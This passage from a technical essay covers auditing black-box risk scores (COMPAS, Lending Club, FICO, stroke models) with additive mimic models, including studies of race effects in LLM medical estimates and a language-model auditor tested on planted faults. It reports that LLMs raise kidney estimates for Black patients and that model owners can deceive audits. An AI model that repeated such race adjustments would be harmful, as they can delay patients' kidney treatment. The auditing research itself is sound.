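Rudin and colleagues consider the models with and without race almost equally accurate. They infer that COMPAS depends at most weakly on race after allowing for age and criminal history. But adding race reduced the error for all four learners, including on the violent score, where the error fell by 3% to 6%.

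A small reduction in error can also accompany a noticeable gap between groups. For a yes/no feature that splits the sample evenly and is unrelated to the other features, the linear model's improvement corresponds to a gap of about 0.22 raw points. In the reconstruction, a four-year age difference has the same effect on the score for someone under 33. If race correlates with the other features, the gap must be larger to produce the same improvement. The results are therefore consistent with a moderate racial gap in the scores, but they don't show what would cause it.

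Two Northpointe researchers, Eugenie Jackson and Christina Mendoza, published a reply that called the formula in the company's guide an informal description and said that variable transformations were beyond the guide's scope. Rudin, Wang and Coker (2020) quote and answer the reply in *Broader Issues Surrounding Model Transparency in Criminal Justice Risk Scoring*, and take it as a sign that COMPAS does transform age.

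Northpointe's reply also pointed out that COMPAS counts arrests, whereas Rudin and colleagues had counted charges when they found that the score depended only weakly on criminal history. When they recalculated with arrests, the lowest scores followed criminal history somewhat more clearly. Part of the weak dependence may have come from their data. That would fit better with the clear effect of priors in the mimic model.

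In the same rejoinder, they argue that inputs missing from ProPublica's data could innocently explain the differences between Black and white defendants. That is possible, but the comparison with outcomes makes it less likely that such inputs explain all of the difference, unless those inputs predict reoffending about as strongly as COMPAS weights them. If biased arrest records overstate the risk of Black defendants, the score's true excess is larger than the difference curve shows. An auditor would need the defendants' questionnaire answers to find out how the racial difference arises.

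### Lending Club and the housing crisis

Lending Club grades loans on a 35-step scale from A1 to G5. Tan and colleagues used loans issued from 2007 to 2011, which were old enough to show whether the borrower had defaulted. These data posed fewer problems than the COMPAS data. The GAM with pair terms copied the grades almost as well as a random forest, and the test showed no sign of missing features.

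Having a mortgage raised the risk of default more for loans from 2007 and 2008, around the time of the subprime mortgage crisis, than for later loans. In the outcome model, this interaction between loan year and home ownership reached 0.2 in log-odds, enough to raise a default probability of 10% to about 12%. Its range was much smaller in the mimic model. Tan and colleagues suggest that Lending Club may have updated its score cautiously, with some delay, as economic conditions changed.

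Lack of foresight would explain the flatter pair term in 2007 and 2008 equally as well as slow updating. The outcome model was trained on defaults that happened after Lending Club had graded the loans. A lender that refitted its score every day in 2007 would still have had to rely on older loans, which could not show how homeowners would fare in the crisis.

The later years are a better test of whether the company updated slowly. If it did, the extra penalty for a mortgage should appear in its grades in 2009 or 2010, when it was already fading from the outcomes. If the penalty never appears, the company may have treated the crisis as temporary or not adjusted for it at all. An auditor should also purify the pair terms before comparing their ranges.

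### Additive copies of language models

An auditor of a language model can write the prompts, so the audit table contains every input to the decision. This avoids the main problem with COMPAS. Han, Kim and colleagues (2026) used this approach in *Surrogate modeling for interpreting black-box LLMs in medical predictions*. They approximated GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro with linear formulas, the simplest kind of GAM. The model versions were from 2023 and 2024, so the results may not hold for newer models.

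For cardiovascular disease, they invented 20,000 patients with 20 risk factors, drawing each factor independently. They described each patient in a sentence and asked each model ten times for the patient's ten-year risk. The linear copies had an R-squared of 0.68 to 0.88. In the copies, diabetes added 14.6 percentage points to GPT-4's estimate, 8.3 to Claude's and 4.9 to Gemini's.

A second experiment concerned the kidneys' filtration rate, which measures how well they clean the blood. Doctors estimate it from age, sex and blood levels of creatinine, a waste product. A 2009 equation also raised the estimate for Black patients, but a 2021 version dropped race after scientists rejected the adjustment. Han and colleagues had the models estimate the rate for another 20,000 invented patients, then fitted the equation's formula, including a factor for race, to those estimates. This time the R-squared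 was 0.84 to 0.96.

| Source of the estimate | Factor for Black patients | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| 2009 equation | 1.159 | 1.144 to 1.170 |
| GPT-4 | 1.153 | 1.149 to 1.158 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1.227 | 1.224 to 1.230 |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1.008 | 1.005 to 1.010 |

GPT-4 rated the kidney function of Black patients about 15% higher than that of otherwise identical white patients, and Claude rated it about 23% higher. These differences are the average effect of changing "White" to "Black" in the prompt. Such overestimates can hide kidney disease and delay treatment. The race curve for COMPAS could reflect an answer missing from the data, but these differences cannot, because each prompt contained only age, sex, creatinine and race, and race was unrelated to the other three.

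An additive copy could still miss differences between groups of patients. In a lung function experiment, Han and colleagues fitted separate formulas for men and women. GPT-4's estimates of lung capacity were 0.162 liters lower for Black women than for white women, but the gap between Black and white men was only 0.013 liters. A single formula with one term for race would have hidden this interaction.

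Some of the smaller effects in the heart experiment are doubtful. The regression treated each patient's ten answers as independent, although answers to the same prompt tend to be alike. If the ten were identical, the correct intervals would be about 3.2 times as wide, and those for uric acid in Gemini's copy (reported as −0.071 to −0.021) and waist–hip ratio in GPT-4's would include zero. The race factors for kidney function do not have this problem because Han and colleagues collected only one answer per patient.

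The study had no outcome model, but Han and colleagues applied the heart-risk copies to 357,113 real people in the UK Biobank, a long-running health study. Within ten years, 6.4% of them had a heart attack or stroke. The copies ranked these people slightly better than a standard American risk calculator, with a concordance of 0.732 to 0.740 against 0.727. Concordance is a version of the AUC that accounts for when events happen. However, GPT-4's copy predicted an average risk of 13.7%, about twice the observed rate.

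These figures measure the overall accuracy of the copies, so they don't show whether any single effect is too large. To find out whether 14.6 points for diabetes is too many, an auditor would have to fit the same kind of formula to the Biobank outcomes and compare the coefficients. For kidney function, the 2021 equation is a partial substitute because it has no term for race.

Two studies of lending decisions each contain part of such an audit. In *Fair outputs, Biased Internals* (2026), the researchers asked a language model to approve or deny mortgages and allowed only A or B as answers. They then regressed both the decisions and the model's decision margin on credit-score groups and on whether the applicant had a typically Black name, controlling for income, location, loan amount and loan-to-value ratio. If the margin is the difference between the model's internal scores for A and B, it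 equals the log-odds of approval. It would then suit a mimic model better than the decisions, because it also separates narrow approvals from clear ones. But the researchers compared the model's decisions with each other, not with actual repayments.

*Interpreting LLMs as Credit Risk Classifiers* (2025) compares three small open language models, from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families, with a boosted-tree model at predicting whether borrowers repaid. The researchers asked the language models for a probability of repayment and, separately, whether each feature had a positive, negative or neutral effect. A language model's statement that income has a positive effect does not show that its probabilities rise with income. A GAM fitted to those probabilities would show whether they do, and comparing it with a second GAM fitted to the actual repayments would show whether they rise by the right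 amount.

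## Confirming a finding and testing the audit on planted faults

A difference curve compares two fitted models, even when it passes the statistical tests. If the mimic model penalizes youth, the lender's model may do the same, or the fit may have shifted part of the effect of a short credit history onto age. An auditor who can submit cases to the black-box model can usually find out which is true with a simple experiment.

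### Changing one feature and holding the rest

The auditor turns the curve into a prediction and tries it on real cases:

1. Write down the claim before making any queries. According to the mimic model's curve, changing an applicant's age from 45 to 21 should add 8 points.
2. Draw a few hundred applicants aged about 45 at random, from cases that played no part in fitting the mimic model.
3. Get two scores for each applicant, one with the real age and one with the age set to 21, leaving every other feature alone.
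4. Count the scores that rise, and record the average change and how much the changes vary.

With 400 applicants, a share near 70% has a margin of error of about 4.5 percentage points, which is precise enough for most purposes. The count can mislead without the average, because many small rises can hide a few large falls. The table gives four invented results.

| Scores that rise | Average change | Likely reading |
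|---|---|---|
| 392 of 400 | +7.8 | The lender's model penalizes youth much as the curve shows. |
| 0 of 400 | 0 | The model does not use age. The curve picked up a correlated feature, such as credit history. |
| 200 of 400 | +8.0 | Half the applicants gain about 16 points and half gain none, so age interacts with another feature. |
| 395 of 400 | +2.9 | The model uses age, but most of the penalty in the curve belongs to other features or to copying error. |

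The experiment involves no defaults, so whether the penalty is too large remains a question for the outcome model.

### The FICO example

Tan and colleagues ran this kind of check on a neural network trained on credit data that FICO released in 2018 for a competition in explainable modeling. The data describe homeowners who applied for a line of credit. The data dictionary, as reproduced in the software toolkit AI Explainability 360, defines a "bad" outcome as being at least 90 days late with a payment at some point in two years. FICO encouraged competitors to make predicted risk move in only one direction as each of 16 features increased.

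The network's distilled curves had the expected direction for 15 of the 16 features. The exception was the number of months since the applicant last opened a credit account. FICO expected risk to fall as this number grew, but the curve rose. The curves from partial dependence, averaged Shapley values and averaged gradients also rose.

Tan and colleagues then tested the network directly. They set the feature to values across its range in every case and compared the network's predictions. Predicted risk rose with the feature for 70% of the cases, which confirmed that the curve described the network's average behaviour.

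If this feature had no interactions in the network, the share would have been 0% or 100%, not 70%. The curve therefore gives the wrong direction, or at least too simple a pattern, for about three applicants in ten. Tan and colleagues do not report how far the predictions moved in either group.

Some of the altered cases could not exist, because the experiment changed the time since the latest account was opened but not the number of accounts opened in the past 12 months. An applicant who opened three accounts in the past 12 months, for example, cannot have opened the latest one two years ago. When a real applicant stops opening accounts, both features change. The network's predicted risk falls as the number of recent accounts falls, as FICO expected, so waiting could still lower the risk overall. Changing the two features together would show whether it does.

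The check also leaves open whether the network is wrong. Nobody compared the network with a model fitted to the recorded outcomes, only with FICO's expectation, which could be mistaken. The same dictionary lists risk as falling when the number of accounts ever 60 or more days late rises, which looks like an error. An additive model in the AI Explainability 360 tutorial partly substitutes for the missing comparison. It was fitted directly to the recorded outcomes, and a penalty on complexity left it with 14 features, which do not include the months since the last new account. This suggests that the feature adds little once the others are known, so the data give no strong support for either the network's rise or the fall that FICO expected.

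### When the auditor cannot query

If the auditor cannot query the model, they can test a finding on fresh cases, preferably ones the lender scored after the audit began. The auditor first writes down a single claim, such as a difference of 0.3 in log-odds between ages 21 and 45, then refits both models to the new loans and tests only that difference. Because this is a single test chosen in advance, it needs no correction for searching many features.

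Fresh cases can also expose a fault that the original comparison hid. Suppose the audit data include the loans that the lender used to build its score, and 23-year-olds in those loans happened to default unusually often. A flexible score and the outcome model will both learn this chance pattern, so the difference between them will be near zero. The difference will appear in later loans, where the pattern is gone from the defaults but remains in the score. However, fresh cases from the same source do not supply missing features. If the lender knows applicants' job histories and the audit table lacks them, the table will also lack them for new applicants.

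The auditor can also use matched pairs, pairing each applicant under 25 with an older one who has the same district and nearly the same income, debts and credit history, then comparing their scores. If 150 pairs differ by 7 points on average, with a standard deviation of 12, the 95% interval is about 5.1 to 8.9 points. This estimate doesn't assume that the score is a sum of curves, so it checks the mimic model's form as well as its fit. But close pairs are scarce when age and credit history rise together, and the auditor can match only on what the table records.

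A related method, situation testing, comes from discrimination law. Alvarez and Ruggieri (2025), in *Counterfactual Situation Testing*, describe a version that needs only a table of past decisions. For each person who complains, it finds equal numbers of similar people inside and outside that person's protected group, and compares how often each set received the favorable decision. Using several people in each set makes it less likely that one odd decision determines the result.

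Alvarez and Ruggieri also explain why some scholars reject this comparison. In their example, a bank refuses a loan to a woman with a salary of 35,000 and an account balance of 7,048. Situation testing compares her with men who have similar figures. Critics argue that these men are the wrong comparison if women earn less because they are women. Alvarez and Ruggieri instead use a causal model to estimate that she would have had a salary of 50,796 and a balance of 13,852 as a man, and they compare her with men near those values. Their variant needs the bank's model as well as the table, and they acknowledge that no ground truth exists for the causal model. The variant also counts disadvantages already in the records, whereas ordinary pairs and the query experiment test only whether the bank treats equal records equally.

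The third option is to ask the model's owner. In the European Union, people who receive an automated decision can demand an explanation, as the Court of Justice of the European Union's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* judgment (2025) confirmed. A mobile phone operator had refused a woman a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit assessment. The Court held that the company responsible must explain the procedure and principles it actually applied, and that a complex formula is not a sufficient explanation. It may be enough to tell the person how far a change in their data would have altered the result, which amounts to a query experiment run by the owner. If the answer contains trade secrets or other people's data, the company must give that information to the supervisory authority or the court, which decides what the applicant may see.

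The right belongs to the person whose data the company processed, so an outside auditor needs that person's cooperation. The auditor also needs to check the company's answer. The Vienna court that referred the case saw clear signs that the company's information was untrue, because it implied very good credit while the real assessment had led to a refusal. An expert in the case wanted the company to supply a list of scores computed under the same rule for the six months before and after the woman's. The judgment does not make such a list a general requirement, but an auditor who obtained one that included the applicants' features could fit a mimic model to it.

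### Who chooses the cases

A model's owner can make it look better than it is by controlling the cases or the explanation used in the audit. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) reviews this risk at length. Independent sampling reduces the risk because the auditor chooses the cases.

*Manipulation-Proof Oblivious Audits against Deceptive Model Providers* (2026) describes a typical fairness audit in which the auditor measures the gap between two groups' rates of favorable decisions on a chosen set of cases. The provider passes if the gap is below a threshold. That verdict covers only those cases, but if the auditor drew them at random from a complete list, it extends to all applicants, with a margin of error the auditor can calculate.

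Suppose the lender's model penalizes a small group that makes up 3% of applicants. A random sample of 100 applicants has a 95% chance of including at least one member of the group, and a sample of 1,000 will include about 30. A table that the lender selected might include none, however long it is, and neither the fidelity figure nor the difference curves would show that the group was missing.

The list has to come from a source the lender does not control. For COMPAS, it came from a public records request. An auditor of a private lender might recruit borrowers and ask for the scores in their files, or compare a sample of the lender's table with the letters that applicants received. The second check also shows whether the scores in the table are the ones the lender used.

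Outcome data from an independent source helps in the same way. If the auditor gets default records from a credit bureau, the lender cannot change the outcome model by altering its own records. *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge* (2025) studies how an auditor's own knowledge of the truth can protect an audit, and mentions Tan and colleagues' distillation method as an earlier, implicit use of the idea.

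### A blinded test on stroke models

To measure how often an audit catches real faults or reports false ones, which checking one finding does not show, someone has to plant faults and hide the answers from the auditor. Liu and Yang did this in November 2026 with the stroke models mentioned earlier.

Their data came from the International Stroke Trial, which recorded 25 clinical facts about each patient on entry. Using the 11,749 patients who entered up to March 1995, they trained a logistic regression, an Explainable Boosting Machine, a boosted-tree model and a neural network. They did this for two outcomes, death within six months and death or dependency at six months, which gave eight clean models. The 7,686 later patients served as the test set. Each clean model also got three altered copies, with one fault in each copy:

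- A subgroup with risks that are too low. The altered model subtracts 1.0 from the log-odds of patients who meet two or three conditions, such as being 80 or older with a particular stroke syndrome. These subgroups held 6% to 13% of patients.
- A reversed risk factor. Drowsiness, for example, lowers the predicted risk by as much as it raised it in the clean model.
- An arbitrary step. The model adds or subtracts 1.0 above some cut point, such as a systolic blood pressure of 179.

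The auditor was GPT-6 Astra, a language model from OpenAI. It could run code that returned a model's log-odds for any patient it invented, but it had no access to patient records, outcomes or the model's internals. Its instructions were to write a formula that copied the model, a list of problems and a list of unexpected relationships. They did not mention planted faults. GPT-6 Astra audited each of the 32 models three times, and a program graded the replies by rules that Liu and Yang had fixed before the first run.

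The table compares the language model's formulas with the 42-term additive copies an analyst fitted. Fidelity is the mean R-squared on the log-odds for the test patients, and error is the mean absolute difference in log-odds.

| Audited model | R-squared, language model | R-squared, analyst | Error, language model | Error, analyst |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.995 | 0.988 | 0.010 | 0.077 |
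| Explainable Boosting Machine | 0.990 | 0.973 | 0.085 | 0.155 |
| Boosted trees | 0.977 | 0.948 | 0.141 | 0.209 |
| Neural network | 0.941 | 0.925 | 0.269 | 0.302 |
| All 32 models | 0.976 | 0.959 | 0.126 | 0.186 |

The language model's copies were more faithful than the analyst's but much longer, with a median of 128 terms, about 25 of them products of two features. The analyst's copies had only two interactions, so they better show what a readable GAM can achieve. Both kinds of copy did worst on the neural networks, although Liu and Yang had expected the tree models to be hardest. The analyst's typical error on these networks was 0.30, which is above the study's 0.25 threshold for a reported problem. An additive copy of such a network can therefore suggest a small fault, but confirming it requires querying the network.

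### Faults found and faults missed

GPT-6 Astra found the planted fault in 69 of 72 runs, or 96%. It found all the planted subgroups and steps. All three failures were on the same model, a logistic regression in which Liu and Yang had reversed the effect of a visuospatial disorder. That effect was only 0.29 in log-odds, the smallest of the reversed effects. Because the three runs on each model always agreed, the 95% interval of 80% to 99% is based on 24 independent cases instead of 72.

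A script that used only queries found all 24 faults. It searched for subgroups defined by up to three conditions, checked the direction of each factor on a list of known risk factors, and looked for the largest step in each partial dependence curve. Its authors knew which three kinds of fault to look for, while the language model had no list of risk factors and no search procedure. None of the script's 45 reports failed the study's check, but this is weak evidence of precision because the script and the check used the same measures.

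During preparations for the study, an early version of the script found no planted subgroup in a trial on simulated outcomes. Liu and Yang had also noticed that a subgroup's average residual understates the planted shift. For example, suppose half the patients are women, a quarter have some condition regardless of sex, and the model subtracts 1.0 from the log-odds of women with the condition. The best additive copy subtracts 0.25 for women and 0.5 for the condition. These two effects absorb so much of the fault that the subgroup's average residual is only −0.375.

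Liu and Yang's remedy was to add a yes/no term for the subgroup to the additive fit and read its coefficient, which is exactly −1.0 in this example. An auditor who finds a suspicious group in a mimic model's residuals should do the same before judging the size of the problem.

### Why most of the reports failed

The language model reported many problems besides the planted ones, 1,132 in all. The program could check 1,089 of them against the audited models, and 655, or 60%, failed. Liu and Yang had expected at most 10% to fail. To pass, a step or a subgroup's departure had to be at least 0.25 in log-odds in the reported direction, and a reversed factor had to have a negative average effect. The authors later sorted the failures by cause:

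| Reported problem | Checkable | Passed | Real but too small | True for some patients | Not found |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Step | 921 | 378 | 409 | 50 | 84 |
| Reversed direction | 113 | 22 | 0 | 29 | 62 |
| Subgroup | 55 | 34 | 3 | 0 | 18 |
| All | 1,089 | 434 | 412 | 79 | 164 |

Most of the failed reports therefore described real features of the model that were too small to pass. Boosted trees and Explainable Boosting Machines predict in steps by design, and the language model listed those steps as problems, reporting about 20 per run compared with 1.5 for logistic regressions. Only 15% of the checkable reports described something the program could not find in the model, but the share was 55% for reports of reversed directions. Liu and Yang chose the categories after seeing the results, so the exact split is less certain than the 60%.

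A reader who does not know whether a model is faulty cannot trust the top item on the list without checking it. Of the 69 runs that found the planted fault, 68 listed it first. But 21 of the 24 runs on clean models also reported at least one problem, and in 11 of these the program did not find the first problem listed. Such a problem may exist only for the kind of patient the language model constructed, or not at all. The check needs only queries, so a program can run it on every report before a person reads any of them.

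### What the test leaves open

The study is good evidence that queries alone can expose large faults, but it does not test distill-and-compare, because the search for faults did not use an outcome model. The language model judged the audited models by medical knowledge and by what each patient's other features implied. The faults were also large and took three forms that the prompt listed as problems to report, so the results do not show how the auditor would perform on an unfamiliar kind of fault.

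A comparison with patients' outcomes might have caught the one fault that the language model missed. That fault, a reversal, changed the predicted log-odds of death by 0.58 on average for the 18% of patients with a visuospatial disorder. About 7,600 later patients had known outcomes, and 21.5% of them died. If the disorder were uncorrelated with other features, an outcome model fitted to these patients would estimate its effect with a standard error of about 0.07. Correlation with other deficits would increase the standard error, but a gap of 0.58 should still be detectable. The trial data, the models and the key to the faults are public, so anyone could run this test.

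Comparing the model with outcomes would not reveal a bias in the records, as explained earlier. Liu and Yang (2026), in *Computation, not weight access*, trained a small network on simulated records that missed many deaths among women farmers over 65, as might happen if families took dying patients home. GPT-6 Astra found the subgroup in all six runs that had a calculation tool, because the network predicted a far lower risk for these women than their age, sex and occupation implied separately. Audits with the tool did as well with queries alone as with the network's weights. A script that fitted an additive copy to the network and searched the residuals matched the four other language models in the study. Searching the scores for large interactions is therefore a useful supplement to the difference curves when an auditor suspects the records.

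### Unexpected relationships in later patients

A faithful copy reproduces whatever the black-box model learned, including noise. Liu and Yang measured this by testing the unexpected relationships that GPT-6 Astra found in the eight clean stroke models. A relationship held if a regression on the later patients, adjusted for all 25 inputs, showed an effect in the stated direction and its 95% interval excluded zero. The last column counts only relationships that had already passed the same test in the training data.

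| Source of the relationships | Held in later patients | Held after a check on the training data |
|---|---|---|
| Language model | 68 of 601 (11%) | 34 of 103 (33%) |
| Regression scan of the training data | 28 of 101 (28%) | 25 of 82 (30%) |
| Strongest interactions in the models | 35 of 348 (10%) | 18 of 79 (23%) |
| Random pairs of features | 20 of 348 (6%) | 2 of 17 (12%) |

The scan did better in the middle column partly because its list was shorter and contained only its strongest candidates. After the check on the training data, the two rates were nearly equal. If each relationship is counted once per outcome, 19 of the language model's relationships survived both tests, and the scan had found 16 of those without any black-box model.

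Some of the other 89% may be real, because a weak interaction can easily fail to reach significance in 7,600 patients. Still, the models' strongest interactions held only slightly more often than random pairs, so an auditor should not treat a striking pattern in a mimic model as a discovery about people. Even a pattern that is only noise is part of the model and affects every patient or applicant the model scores.

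### Can people read the curves?

An accurate curve is of little use if readers misunderstand it. The comparison of curves and trees mentioned earlier was part of a larger user study by Tan and colleagues, whose 50 participants were doctoral students in technical fields or graduates who had taken a machine learning course. Each participant saw one explanation of the neural network that predicted bicycle rentals. They ranked the features by importance, described how demand depended on the hour, calculated the effect of raising the temperature from 15 to 20 at 11 o'clock, and looked for an error in the data.

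The study had three stages, and each stage randomly assigned participants to one of two explanations. The percentages imply groups of 12, 7 and 6 people. The RMSE measures each explanation's error against real rentals.

| Explanation | RMSE | Ranked top two features correctly | Described rush hour | Worked out the temperature effect | Found the data error | Average minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
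| Five GAM curves | 1.07 | 75% | 42% | 33% | 33% | 11.7 |
| Tree, four levels | 1.16 | 58% | 0% | 25% | 8% | 17.5 |
| Two GAM curves | 1.14 | 100% | 29% | 14% | – | 7.2 |
| Tree, two levels | 1.30 | 86% | 0% | 100% | – | 6.2 |
| Linear model, two features | 1.54 | 83% | 0% | 83% | – | 5.2 |
| Five rules | 1.47 | 0% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 14.9 |

The curves showed patterns best. Three-quarters of those with five curves noticed that demand peaked in the mornings and afternoons, counting the 33% who described this without mentioning rush hour. Readers of the larger tree mostly described a single rise and fall over the day. About 45% of those with five curves ranked all five features correctly, and nobody with the larger tree or the rules did.

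Some of these gaps could be due to chance. Five people with curves mentioned rush hour, and none with the larger tree did. If the explanations were equally clear, that split would arise about 4% of the time. The split for the data error was four to one, and a split at least that uneven would arise about 32% of the time.

The linear model was the quickest to read and the most misleading. Everyone who used it described demand as simply increasing with the hour, as the linear model shows, but the network doesn't predict that pattern.

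An audit requires comparing a mimic model's curve with an outcome model's, judging intervals and dealing with correlated features, but participants in the study did none of these. The temperature question comes closest because it requires finding the difference between two points on a curve, and most participants who had curves got it wrong. An audit report that relies on the gap between ages 21 and 45 should therefore print the gap and its interval next to the plot.
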